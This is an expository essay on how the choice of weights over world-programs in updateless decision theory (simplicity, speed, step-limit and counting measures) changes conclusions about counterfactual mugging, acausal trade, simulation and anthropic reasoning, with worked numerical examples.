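# How the Measure over Computations Changes Conclusions about Acausal Trade and Simulation

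## Why does an updateless agent need weights over all computations?

In standard decision theory, an agent lists the ways the world might be, gives each a probability, and chooses the action with the highest average value, weighted by those probabilities. Usually the list is short and the probabilities come from experience. Some decision theorists have considered an agent whose list includes every world a computer program could generate, and which keeps counting worlds that its own observations seem to rule out. This agent needs weights for the worlds before it has any experience, so the weights must come from a rule, called a *measure*. The choice of measure determines whether the agent should do a favour for someone in another universe, and whether it should humour a being that might be simulating it.

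### Worlds as programs

The computer engineer Wei Dai introduced the framework in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm S, which receives an input X, a string of bits containing all its memories and sensations, and must return an output Y. If S returns Y rather than Z, it follows mathematically that every program that calls S as a subroutine with input X continues with Y. The choice also affects programs that never call S but contain a subroutine logically related to it, such as one that always gives the same answer as S or one that returns only the first bit of S's answer. Dai then treats the physical universe as another such program, which calls S where the agent's brain or circuitry is. A *world-program* is a computer program whose run is, or contains, a whole world.

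An agent does not know which world-program it lives in, so it needs preferences about many of them. In the general case, Dai gives it a utility function over lists of histories, with one history for each program. If what the agent wants from one program does not depend on what happens in the others, its preferences split into a value for each program's history and a set of weights across the programs. This independence assumption does not hold for someone who wants Shakespeare's plays to survive in at least one world but cares little whether they also survive in a second.

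Dai's default is to put everything on the list. He takes from the physicist Max Tegmark the idea of a Level IV multiverse, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. He does so because nobody can rule this out, and because an agent might care directly about mathematical structures whether or not they exist physically. Most of the arguments about trade and simulation need only the narrower assumption that every computation runs somewhere. But a list of computations leaves out some possibilities. In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, David Matolcsi recalls an old puzzle of Dai's about aliens who have proved honest and kind, and who say they own a halting oracle, a device that correctly answers, for any program, whether it will ever stop. No program can do that, so an agent whose list holds only programs must give the aliens' claim a weight of exactly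 zero, however honest they have been.

### Counterfactual mugging

The case for keeping every world on the list comes from a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov posted as *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a stock character in this literature who predicts people reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over $100 on tails. On tails, Omega explains all this and asks for the $100. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

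½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950 dollars,

and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. After the toss, with the coin showing tails, the $10,000 is out of reach and the $100 is simply a loss.

An agent that updates in the normal way gives heads a weight of zero once it has seen tails, scales tails up to one, compares −100 with 0 and keeps its money. LessWrong's encyclopaedia entry *updateless decision theory* describes how this happens under both of the leading theories. Causal decision theory counts only what an action brings about, and evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the rest of the world. Agents of either kind refuse Omega on tails, although they would have agreed to pay if asked early enough. Because their preference changes, they have a reason to commit themselves in advance.

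An *updateless agent* never makes the move that causes the reversal. It picks a policy, meaning a complete mapping from what it might observe to what it would do, and it picks the one that is best by the weights it started with. From its observations it learns which line of the policy to carry out, and the weights stay where they were. Write wᵢ for the weight of world-program i, and Uᵢ(π) for the value of what happens in that world if the agent's policy is π. The agent chooses the π that maximizes

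V(π) = w₁U₁(π) + w₂U₂(π) + w₃U₃(π) + …

The arguments about acausal trade and simulation all apply this one rule. What they disagree about is mostly the w's.

It matters that the rule ranks policies rather than single actions. In an example from LessWrong, an experimenter shows an agent a coin and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, while also simulating what the agent would have said had the coin landed the other way. If the two answers differ, the agent gets nothing. An agent that optimizes each answer separately can get stuck on $10 because it expects its counterpart to say $10. An agent that compares whole policies sees that answering $20 either way is best. Dai's first version of the rule had the flaw of optimizing each answer separately, which he later fixed.

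McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out the repaired procedure. Before any input arrives, the algorithm computes for every mapping f the quantity

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where E runs over lists of histories and M(f, E) is how strongly the agent expects the list E if it implements f. It keeps the best mapping and from then on only looks up answers. M is needed because working out what a program will do can be very hard, so even an agent that knew the text of every world-program would be unsure what its policy leads to. Dai calls this an open problem and simply assumes a "mathematical intuition" that produces the estimates. If U is a weighted sum over programs, the weights come out in front, and EU(f) turns into V(π) with each Uᵢ read as an expected value.

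### Why the weights stay put

In ordinary life, an agent that keeps its original weights after an observation makes the same choices as one that updates them. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls. A program draws the balls one by one, asks the agent before each draw for the probability of red, and scores the answers logarithmically. Suppose the first ball is red. The agent's answer to the situation "one red so far" affects its score only in the orderings that begin with red. The other orderings keep their original weight, but they add the same constant to the expected score of every possible answer, so they don't affect which answer is best. Among the orderings that begin with red, the second ball is red in four cases out of nine, so the best answer is 4/9, which is also what Bayesian updating gives.

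Counterfactual mugging gives a different result because Omega's prediction in the heads world depends on what the agent does on tails. The heads term changes with the policy, so it does not cancel.

Many people object to this. One commenter on Nesov's post asked, "why are you using your old prior instead of your current posterior?" A symmetrical version of the game partly answers the question. Suppose Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent who always pays gains $9,900 on either side, while one who keeps the $100 because the other side did not happen gains nothing. Ignoring the outcome that did not happen can therefore leave an agent worse off however the coin lands. This does not prove that one should pay in Nesov's original game, where an agent who pays on tails simply loses $100.

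Nesov's sum uses one-half because Omega tossed a fair coin. If heads had weight w and tails 1 − w, paying would be the better policy when 10,000w exceeds 100(1 − w), which means w must be greater than 1/101. An agent that gave the heads world a weight of less than about one per cent should refuse. No coin toss sets the weights of two world-programs with different laws of nature, so the agent needs another basis for choosing w.

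Another commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* illustrated the difficulty with No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. Let No-mega have weight p and Omega 1 − p. Paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only while p is below about 0.33. A commenter who worked this through used payoffs of 10 and −1, which gives a threshold of 9/29, slightly lower than with Nesov's own sums. The result holds even for an agent that can see it is dealing with Omega, because an updateless agent still gives weight to No-mega's world.

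The set of all computations contains a No-mega for every Omega. It also contains worlds in which people get what they want in proportion to how much of their skin they cover in red body paint, an example from a commenter on Dai's later post *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). Every policy is the best one in some world. An updateless agent cannot use its observations to dismiss any of these worlds, so it needs weights over all computations to prefer one policy to another.

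### Trade and simulation

The weights matter most where a policy has effects outside the agent's own world. In *acausal trade*, two agents who cannot communicate each do something the other wants, based on a prediction of what the other does. LessWrong's *acausal trade* has a toy case in which one agent values time, the other values space, and each may be in a universe rich in the thing it has no use for. In a version with made-up numbers, the time-lover is in a space-rich world, where it can produce either 1 unit of value for itself or 10 for the space-lover. The space-lover is in a time-rich world, where it can produce either 1 unit for itself or 10 for the time-lover. If both produce value for themselves, each gets 1 in its own world, whereas if both produce value for the other, each gets 10 in the other's world.

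With equal weights, both agents are better off trading. But the time-lover gives up 1 unit in its own world for 10 in the space-lover's, so it gains only if its own world weighs less than ten times as much as the space-lover's. If either world weighs more than ten times as much as the other, the agent in the heavier world would lose by trading, so they don't trade. Cheating doesn't help either agent, at least if the predictions are good, because a partner that can foresee cooperation can also foresee a plan to back out at the last moment, and will then keep its own unit too.

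A *simulator* is an agent that runs a computation containing a copy of another agent, and the obvious way for Omega to predict someone is to be a simulator. The agent who hears "tails, please pay me" could then be the original, who would lose $100 by paying, or the copy, whose answer determines whether the original gets $10,000. The two have the same memories, so neither can tell which one it is. An updateless agent doesn't need to know, because its policy determines what both of them do. LessWrong notes that causal and evidential agents can also decide to pay if they take seriously the chance that they are the copy.

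Suppose a simulator runs ten thousand copies of an agent and rewards those that obey it. An agent that obeys earns a reward in ten thousand simulations but loses something in its *home world*, the unsimulated world it takes itself to be in. Whether it should obey depends on how the weight of the home world compares with the combined weight of the simulations. Those weights could be set by counting the copies, or by the length or running time of the programs, and these methods can give opposite answers.

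### What the weights might be

So far wᵢ has been a number in a sum, with no explanation of what it measures. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* Dai goes through four interpretations, each of which he had held at some point.

On the mainstream view, only one possible world is real, and a world's weight is the degree of belief that it is the real one. Dai finds it arbitrary that only one world should be real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so it would also be very lucky for the real one to have anybody in it. And nobody knows anything about the process that selects the real world, so the beliefs have no basis.

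A second view is that all possible worlds are real, and a weight is a degree of belief about which of them one is in. Before any observation there seems to be no reason to favour one world over another. Yet the weights cannot all be equal. (With infinitely many worlds, any equal positive weight adds up to infinity, and a weight of zero adds up to nothing.)

Worlds may instead differ in how real they are, and a world's weight is how real it is. People who hold this view call this quantity "measure" or "reality fluid". But it is still arbitrary why some worlds should be more real than others, and we still don't know what process determines how real each one is.

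Finally, all possible worlds might be real, and a weight might represent how much the agent cares about each. Expected utility multiplies probability by value, so the weight can be part of the value instead of the probability. Caring more about one world than another is just as arbitrary, but Dai thinks this may be less of a problem because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values. He also sees a downside, since this adds another hard problem to those already classed as "values", where it may never be solved.

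All four readings involve an arbitrary choice of weights. Weights that an agent holds before observing anything ought to express total ignorance, but any definite set of weights contains information. A popular proposal is to weight worlds by how likely a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, is to output them when given random input. The weights then depend on which of the many such machines is picked. Matolcsi imagines a friend who puts the chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room at 50 per cent. On some convoluted machine with Bigfoot built into its programming language, "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door" is a very short program, so by that machine's weights the friend is being reasonable. With unlimited evidence the choice of machine would stop mattering, but nobody has unlimited evidence about the next room. Dai also considers the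 reply that evolution has built sensible weights into our genes, but this only moves the question back, since evolution, to the extent that it resembles learning, must have had a starting point too. He ends up leaning towards reading the weights as care, because that reading best tolerates an arbitrary choice.

### Same sums, different replies

The interpretation of the weights doesn't affect the arithmetic. In V(π), each weight appears only multiplied by a value, so doubling a world's weight and halving every value in it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the agent's choices whether a factor of 0.9 was a belief, an amount of reality or a degree of concern.

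Dai (2001) made this point years earlier in *relevance of the real measure*, a post to a mailing list about theories on which all universes exist. Dai imagines two universes, A with measure 0.9 and B with measure 0.1, whose histories are identical until an experiment comes out differently in A and B. Someone offers an even bet of $10 on A's outcome. The expected gain, weighted by measure, is 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8, so the standard advice is to take the bet. But a person who cares only about what happens in B will turn it down, and Dai could find no mistake in that.

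Hal Finney replied to Dai on the list that there is a reason to care more about high-measure worlds. He argued that measure determines how likely we are to experience one thing rather than another, so a bettor who ignores it will most likely experience losing. Labelling a simulated world 0.9 can't change the lives of the people in it, he said, but running the simulation nine times as often might make a difference. Dai answered that the people inside couldn't tell nine runs from one, and that it was still not obvious why anyone should care nine times as much. He added that people also care about things they will never observe, as when they write wills. Dai agreed that if there were only one universe, evolution would eliminate people who bet on B, the low-measure universe. But if both universes are real, they do very well in B while conventional bettors do well in A, so he considered the situation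 symmetrical. Finney answered that we are more likely to find ourselves in high-measure worlds, because that is what measure means. I find it hard to see how either could have persuaded the other, since Finney's definition of measure included this link to experience and Dai's did not.

The same trade-off between weights and values appears in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once on heads and twice on tails, and a drug erases her memory of the first waking. Some people think she should assign heads a probability of a half when she wakes, and others think a third. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) shows that an evidential decision theorist who says a half generally acts like a causal decision theorist who says a third, so her actions do not reveal which probability she assigns.

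Matolcsi tries to measure Sleeping Beauty's probability of heads by offering her a choice at each waking between chocolate if the coin fell heads and chocolate with probability p. Her probability of heads is the p at which she is indifferent between the two. If eating two chocolates and forgetting the first is worth twice as much as eating one, that p is 1/3. If it is worth no more than eating one, she compares the chances of getting at least one chocolate, which are ½ for the first offer and ½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²) for the second. These are equal at p ≈ 0.382. So her answer to what looked like a question about belief depends on how she values repeated experience.

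The readings do differ in how an agent can justify its choices. In counterfactual mugging, for example, one might object that the heads world never happened, so there is no point in paying for its sake. If only one world is real, this objection is strong, because an agent that sees tails learns that the heads world was not the real one and can defend paying only as part of a policy that was good in advance. If all worlds are real and the weights are beliefs about location, the agent knows that it is not in the heads world, but somebody is, and it may pay for that person's sake. If the weights are amounts of reality or of care, seeing tails gives no reason to change them, since the heads world is as real as before and the agent may care about it just as much. The reality and care readings therefore fit an updateless agent much more naturally than the others do.

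The meaning of the weights also affects how agents should handle disagreements. If weights measure how real worlds are, two agents with different weights cannot both be right, and each can try to convince the other that it is mistaken. If weights measure how much an agent cares about each world, neither agent need be mistaken, and it may make sense for them to bargain. It is also disputed whether an agent could then choose any weights it likes. Under any of the readings, though, the choice of weights has practical consequences. Dai gave the example of the speed prior, a measure that gives less weight to worlds that take long to compute. Someone who adopted it, even purely as a statement of what they care about, should act as if they expected large-scale quantum computers to be impossible.

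## How do simplicity, speed and other measures weigh the same worlds?

An agent needs a rule for calculating its weights, whatever it takes them to mean. The rules in this literature are based on a world-program's length in bits and its running time in steps, and different rules can rank the same worlds in opposite orders.

In an invented example, the home world, H, has a 1,000-bit program that takes 2^400 steps to compute the world's history up to the agent's decision. A distant world, D, has simpler laws and so a program of only 900 bits, but D is vast and takes 2^600 steps. S is a cut-down simulation that computes only the agent and its immediate surroundings. It takes just 2^100 steps, but its program is 1,050 bits long because it has to describe the agent directly instead of letting simple laws produce one. S is a standalone program here, with no simulator in another world running it.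 Nobody knows figures like these for any real world.

### The simplicity measure

The *simplicity measure* gives a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964 as part of a theory of how to predict from data. If fair coin tosses determine each bit of a universal machine's input, the probability that the first L bits match a given L-bit program is 2^(−L).

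Several programs can produce the same world, so the weight of a world is a sum. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the exact definition, using a machine that reads its input in one direction and writes its output in one direction, without ever revising what it has written. Let x be a string of bits that records a world's history. A program is minimal for x if it makes the machine print something that begins with x, and no shorter opening piece of the program does the same. The weight of x is then

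M(x) = Σ 2^(−L(p)), summed over all minimal programs p for x.

A world can get a high weight from one short program or from many longer ones. No minimal program for a given world is the beginning of another, so no sequence of coin tosses counts twice, and the programs' weights sum to at most 1.

M does not quite behave like a probability. The weight of x can be greater than the combined weights of "x followed by 0" and "x followed by 1", because some programs print x and then never print anything more. Neth describes two repairs, which are to rescale the weights so that they add up or to treat the missing weight as the probability that the string ends at x. The second is natural for an agent weighing worlds, because it gives the missing weight to worlds whose history stops at x.

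In the example, if each world has only one program, D outweighs H by a factor of 2^100 and H outweighs S by a factor of 2^50. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, or reference machine, because a program for one machine needs a compiler in front of it to run on another. According to *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, this choice can change a string's weight by at most a constant factor, equal to the probability of guessing the compiler. But a 100-bit compiler could cancel D's lead over H.

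H would have more weight if it had many programs instead of one. The length of the shortest program for a string x is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x). *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives an example of a string with three programs of length K(x) and four that are one bit longer. Together these contribute 3 + 4 × ½ = 5 times 2^(−K(x)). For programs that print a string and halt, this multiple stays below a fixed limit however long the string is, because a string with many programs also has a short one.

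The proof uses a machine, T, that runs all programs in turn and gives each string they print an address in a branching tree of bits. If a five-bit program prints 11011, T gives that string a six-bit address, such as 000010. If a three-bit program later prints 11011 too, T gives it a four-bit address, 0010. So the greater the combined weight of a string's programs, the shorter its address. The address 0010 is itself a program for T, which makes T rebuild the tree and print 11011. A universal machine can imitate T at the cost of a fixed number of extra bits, so the shortest program for a string is never much longer than its summed weight would suggest. (For M, which also counts programs that never halt, Péter Gács showed in 1983 that the match is not quite this close.)

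*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) contains a related bound. Among programs that print x and halt, those at least k bits longer than the shortest have at most a constant times 2^(−k) of the total weight. The programs for H that are 100 bits longer than the shortest therefore add almost nothing to its weight, however many there are.

No program can compute M exactly, because that would require a halting oracle to tell which of the programs still running will ever print x. An approximation can run all programs for longer and longer, adding weight whenever another one prints x, but we can never tell from it how much weight is still to come. Neth argues that this puts defenders of the simplicity measure in a dilemma. They answer the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by saying that predictions based on different machines converge as data come in, and they answer the objection that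 M is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. These replies conflict because computable approximations do not always converge.

Even the first reply does little for an updateless agent, because its weights for H and D never change. Two agents who use different machines may come to agree about tomorrow's weather, but no amount of data will make them agree about how much D counts.

### Equal weights lead back to simplicity

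An ignorant agent can come to favor short programs without starting from a bias toward them. It cannot weight infinitely many programs equally, but it can put equal weight on all programs of some fixed length N and then let N grow. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that this gives the simplicity measure.

Take N = 10. There are 1,024 strings of ten bits, so each gets a weight of 1/1,024. Suppose that the machine reads the three bits 101 and then never asks for any more input. Every ten-bit string that begins with 101 then makes the machine do the same thing, whatever the other seven bits are. There are 2^7 = 128 such strings, with a total weight of 128/1,024, or 1/8, which is 2^(−3). A program of six bits has only 2^4 = 16 padded versions, with a total weight of 1/64, or 2^(−6). In general, a program of L bits has 2^(N−L) padded versions with a weight of 2^(−N)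 each, and

2^(N−L) × 2^(−N) = 2^(−L).

A program's weight doesn't depend on N, so raising N only brings longer programs into the count. With N = 2,000, for example, H has 2^1000 padded versions and D has 2^1100, so D again outweighs H by a factor of 2^100.

The *Treatise* takes this to justify Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief, because the argument starts from indifference and ends with a preference for simplicity. The result is real, but the indifference is over input strings to a particular kind of machine. The exact factor of 2^(−L) depends on the machine ignoring whatever follows the program. Many compilers would reject a program with junk at the end, so padding would have to be working code that has no effect.

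The simplicity measure counts brevity only once, through the weight 2^(−L), because M adds up minimal programs only and leaves out their padded versions. A commenter under *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* points out that counting the padded versions too would make no difference, since any dead code that fits into a short program also fits into a longer one, and the ratio between them stays the same. Another commenter finds that equal weights on all programs below some maximum length barely differ from Solomonoff's rule. This is because, of the 2^(N+1) − 2 strings with at most N bits, 2^(N−L+1) − 1 begin with a given program of L bits, a fraction of almost exactly 2^(−L).

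### Levin's cost and the FAST algorithm

The simplicity measure ignores running time. An address counts as a short program even though the machine T has to run an immense number of other programs to look it up. In *The Speed Prior* (2002), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber objected that M gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute.

Leonid Levin, another computer scientist, had already combined length and time in one number. If a program of L bits takes T steps to compute x, its cost is

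L + log T,

with the logarithm to base 2, and the *Levin complexity* of x, or Kt(x), is the lowest cost of any program for x. An extra bit costs as much as a doubling of the running time. The logarithm makes sense if one thinks of somebody searching for the program. Trying out every program of L bits for T steps each takes 2^L × T steps, which is 2 to the power L + log T. In the example, H costs 1,000 + 400 = 1,400, D costs 1,500 and S costs 1,150.

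Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* turns Levin's search method into an algorithm, FAST, that computes every computable string. FAST works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of L bits, for L up to i, for 2^(i−L) steps. In phase 3, one-bit programs get four steps, two-bit programs get two and three-bit programs get one. In phase 4, these step counts double, and four-bit programs get one step each. An L-bit program that takes T steps to compute x finishes in the first phase whose number is at least L + log T. FAST therefore reaches S in phase 1,150, H in phase 1,400 and D in phase 1,500.

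Running all programs at once can produce simple strings quickly. Schmidhuber compares FAST, which does this, with an algorithm that lists all strings in order of size. The listing algorithm goes through about 2^n other strings before it reaches a string of n ones. FAST needs a number of steps proportional to n, because a short program that prints ones forever gets a constant share of its time. For a program of L bits, this share is roughly 2^(−L), the same as its weight under the simplicity measure.

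### Schmidhuber's speed prior

A *speed measure* gives a weight that falls with running time as well as length. Schmidhuber derives his version, the speed prior, from an assumption about resources. He supposes that whoever calculated our universe had to work within limits of time and storage. He then postulates that all the strings that the fastest method cannot compute within t steps should have a combined weight inversely proportional to t. Since each phase of FAST takes about twice as long as the one before, he gives phase i the weight 2^(−i). Within a phase, a program of L bits has the weight 2^(−L). The weight of x is therefore

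Σ 2^(−i) × (the sum of 2^(−L(p)) over all programs p that compute x in phase i),

summed over all phases i.

Schmidhuber also gives a procedure, GUESS, that produces strings at random with these weights. GUESS tosses a coin until it comes up heads, and if this takes i tosses, it sets a time limit of 2^i steps. It then starts computing, and whenever the computation needs another input bit, GUESS tosses the coin to supply the bit and halves the time limit. It stops when it has used more steps than the limit.

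GUESS produces H with a probability of about 2^(−2400), which is the product of two probabilities. First, the coin has to supply the 1,000 bits of H's program, which has a probability of 2^(−1000). Second, each of those 1,000 requests halves the time limit, so GUESS must start with a limit of at least 2^1400 to have 2^400 steps left. This requires that the first heads not come up before toss 1,400, which has a probability of about 2^(−1400).

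Length has entered the calculation twice, once in guessing the program and once in shrinking the time limit. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that this holds in general. Up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior gives x the weight

Σ 2^(−2L(p)) / T(p),

where T(p) is the time that program p takes to compute x. In the example, D has 100 fewer bits than H, which now counts for 200, but the logarithm of its running time is 200 higher. So D also gets 2^(−2400), and H and D are level. S gets 2^(−2200) and outweighs each of them by 2^200.

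The case for Schmidhuber's postulate depends on what the weights represent. If someone with limited computing resources is running the universes, it is reasonable to expect those that need more computation to be rarer. If every computation exists without anyone having to run it, or if the weights measure how much an agent cares about each universe, this argument does not apply, and the postulate is as arbitrary as the alternatives.

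### Counting length once

Filan and colleagues propose another speed prior, in which length counts only once:

Σ 2^(−L(p)) / T(p).

This prior weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its Levin cost. It can also be described in terms of FAST. Phase i still has weight 2^(−i), but every program that has computed x by that phase counts equally, without a second factor for its length.

H now gets 2^(−1400), D gets 2^(−1500) and S gets 2^(−1150). S outweighs H by 2^250, and H outweighs D by 2^100. This reverses the order under the simplicity measure, where D came first and S last.

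The new prior satisfies Schmidhuber's postulate, and the proof is short. If no program can compute a string within t steps, every program for that string has weight less than 2^(−L)/t. These programs' factors 2^(−L) add up to at most 1 across all such strings, so the strings' total weight is at most 1/t. The prior also shares a second property with Schmidhuber's. If some program computes the first n bits of a sequence within f(n) steps, then programs that take much longer than f(n) contribute a share of the weight that approaches zero as n grows. Filan and colleagues know of no other priors with both properties.

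Whether length counts once or twice matters most in worlds with random events. Suppose a world contains 50 coin tosses whose results follow no pattern. The program has to list the results, which takes about 50 extra bits. Leaving aside the extra running time, this lowers the world's weight by a factor of about 2^50 if length counts once and 2^100 if it counts twice. The tosses could have come out in 2^50 ways, each giving a different world. Together, these worlds have about as much weight as a single world without the tosses if length counts once, but only about 2^(−50) as much if it counts twice.

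This is also why Filan and colleagues could prove more about their own prior. Some sequences follow a rule that can be computed in a number of steps polynomial in the sequence's length, such as its square or cube. On these, a predictor using either their prior or Schmidhuber's makes a number of errors that grows only with the logarithm of the length. For sequences with an element of chance, they prove that a predictor using their prior does only slightly worse than one who knows the true probabilities. Their method gives no useful guarantee for Schmidhuber's prior on such sequences, and they suspect that none exists.

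These theorems are about how well a prior predicts after a long run of data from a single sequence. An agent deciding how much to do for the inhabitants of D gets no data from D, so it cannot use the theorems to choose a prior.

Speed priors have a practical advantage over M because a program can compute them to any desired accuracy, though not quickly. For Schmidhuber's prior, Filan and colleagues give a method whose running time grows exponentially with the length of the string. For their own prior, the time grows doubly exponentially. They also prove that no method can compute either prior in polynomial time. If a fast method existed, one could use it to build a sequence in which each bit is the one that the prior makes less likely. That sequence would be quick to compute, so a predictor using the prior should make few errors on it, yet the predictor would get every bit wrong.

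Changing the reference machine can affect a speed measure more than the simplicity measure, because it changes running times as well as program lengths. Filan and colleagues assume only that one universal machine can simulate another with a polynomial slowdown, which need not be a constant factor. If the change squared every running time in the example, H would take 2^800 steps and S would take 2^200. With program lengths unchanged, S's lead over H would grow from 2^250 to 2^550.

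### A limit on running time

A cut-off is a cruder way to account for time. Each program keeps its simplicity weight of 2^(−L) if it finishes within a fixed number of steps, and gets zero otherwise. With a limit of 2^200 steps, only S keeps its weight, although its program is longer than those of H and D. The table shows this result alongside those for two higher limits and the other measures. Its last column lists the worlds from heaviest to lightest.

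| Measure | H | D | S | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity, 2^(−L) | 2^(−1000) | 2^(−900) | 2^(−1050) | D, H, S |
| Speed, length counted once, 2^(−L)/T | 2^(−1400) | 2^(−1500) | 2^(−1150) | S, H, D |
| Speed, length counted twice, 2^(−2L)/T | 2^(−2400) | 2^(−2400) | 2^(−2200) | S, then H and D level |
| Limit of 2^200 steps | 0 | 0 | 2^(−1050) | S only |
| Limit of 2^500 steps | 2^(−1000) | 0 | 2^(−1050) | H, S |
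| Limit of 2^700 steps | 2^(−1000) | 2^(−900) | 2^(−1050) | D, H, S |

Any of the three worlds can have the most weight, depending on the step limit. H has no weight if the limit is just under 2^400 steps, but outweighs S by a factor of 2^50 if the limit is 2^400 or more. A world that needs more steps than the limit allows cannot affect the agent's choice, however much is at stake in it. Under the other measures, every world keeps some weight, so it can still affect the choice if enough is at stake.

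Filan and colleagues make a similar complaint about a prediction method that Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. Vovk's method limits each hypothesis's program length and number of steps in advance, based on the length of the string. It runs in polynomial time, which the speed priors cannot do. But it works only for hypotheses within the limits, and the choice of limits is arbitrary. Filan and colleagues' prior needs no such choice because it gives hypotheses gradually less weight as their running time increases.

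### How much longer can a cheap simulation be?

S outweighs H under both speed measures because S takes 2^100 steps and H takes 2^400, which makes S faster by a factor of 2^300. If length counts once, each extra bit halves the weight of S, so S outweighs H as long as its program is less than 300 bits longer. In the example it is only 50 bits longer, so it outweighs H by a factor of 2^250. If length counts twice, as in Schmidhuber's prior, each extra bit divides the weight by four and the limit falls to 150 bits. Under the simplicity measure speed doesn't count, so S weighs less than H if its program is longer by even one bit.

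Three hundred bits is less than 38 characters of ordinary computer text. Describing the subject of a real one-person simulation might take far more than that. The allowance could also be much larger, because it grows by one bit each time H's running time doubles, and a real home world might take very long to compute.

All this applies to a simulation with its own program. If a simulator inside D runs the same computation, the copy of the agent there gets its weight through D's program, and the agent needs a further rule to determine how much. One such rule is a *counting measure*, which gives weight in proportion to the number of copies of the agent, regardless of how each copy arises.

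## How much of a world's weight goes to one agent inside it?

A world's weight does not determine how much weight each agent inside it gets. The simplest rule would give every agent the full weight of its world. Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, considered this rule but immediately rejected it. He was looking for a measure over "observer-instants", single moments of somebody's experience. A program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on forever is very short, so it has a very high weight. Any agent's complete mental state can be written as a string of bits, which is also a number, so the program eventually prints it. If agents inherited their world's full weight, everybody would have to conclude that they were a number in the program's output.

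Dai also considered dividing a world's weight equally among its observer-instants. This requires a definition of an observer, and it fails if a world contains infinitely many observer-instants. His other approach avoids the division by applying the simplicity measure directly to the agent's state. The state's weight is then the total weight of all programs that output it, regardless of which worlds those programs compute to produce it.

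This approach became known as UDASSA, for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution is the simplicity measure, and the assumption is that an agent should treat its present moment as a random draw from all moments of experience, with heavier moments more likely to be drawn. Most later discussion relies on the summary in *UD + ASSA* (Finney 2005). Paul Christiano took up the view on LessWrong in 2011.

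### World length plus location cost

Finney suspected that most of the weight of agents like us comes from programs with two parts. One part generates a universe, and the other finds the agent in it and outputs its state. The length of the second part, in bits, is the agent's *location cost*.

Suppose that H, the home world with the 1,000-bit program, has 2^300 places where an agent could be, all equally hard to describe. Naming one of them takes 300 bits, so the whole program has 1,300 bits and an agent at that place gets a weight of 2^(−1300). (The example omits the bits needed to read the agent's state off the matter at that place, because their number is the same for every ordinary inhabitant of H.) The figure of 300 bits is plausible, since the observable universe has room for roughly 10^83 brain-sized volumes, or about 2^277, and Finney also estimated that finding a brain takes about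 300 bits.

The counter's program might have only 100 bits, but if an agent's state is a billion bits long, locating that state among the counter's numbers takes about a billion more. The agent's weight from the counter is therefore around 2^(−1,000,000,100), which is negligible compared with 2^(−1300).

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, reached a similar rule while asking what makes a physical theory good. He argues that theories describing ever larger worlds eventually lose all predictive power, because nobody can use a theory in which everything happens somewhere to predict what they will see. He therefore adds the observer's location to the theory. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) states the resulting rule as minimizing the length of the world's description plus the length of the observer's. Hutter looks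 for the single shortest pair, whereas UDASSA sums the weights of all pairs that output the same state.

The bits that record chance events can go in either the world's program or the agent's address within it. If every result of 50 coin tosses happens in some branch of the world, as on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world's program need not list the results, but the agent's address needs 50 extra bits to specify its branch. Finney feared that the endless branching of a quantum world would make the address longer than a description of the agent's own state, in which case such a world would give the agent almost no weight. Summing over programs removes part of this problem. If k of the splits made no difference to the agent, 2^k addresses lead to the same state, and adding their weights cancels the k extra bits, so only splits that left a trace in the agent reduce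 its weight.

### Many copies or one landmark

Now let H contain 2^40 copies of the agent, about a trillion, all at ordinary places. Each has a 1,300-bit program, and all these programs output the same state, so their weights add up:

2^40 × 2^(−1300) = 2^(−1260).

Suppose there is also a copy at an unusual place that takes only 60 bits to describe, such as the exact centre of the world, if it has one. This copy gets a weight of 2^(−1060), which is 2^200 times as much as the other trillion copies together. It would take 2^240 ordinary copies to match it.

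Under the counting measure, every copy counts once, including the one at the centre, so the trillion copies together weigh 2^40 times as much as one. Philosophers and cosmologists call this reasoning the *self-indication assumption*. According to *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026), it gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers of the relevant kind, other things being equal. The usual alternative is the *self-sampling assumption*. According to *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026), it holds that an agent should regard itself as randomly selected from some larger population of observers. Dai's discarded rule gives the self-indication assumption, because a world's total weight grows with its population, while his rule of equal division keeps the total the same and so gives the self-sampling assumption.

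Counting copies doesn't work when there are infinitely many. In a reply to Nick Bostrom, Dai (1999) said that a universe may well contain infinitely many observers, but you can't be equally likely to be each of them, for the same reason that infinitely many worlds can't all have equal weight.

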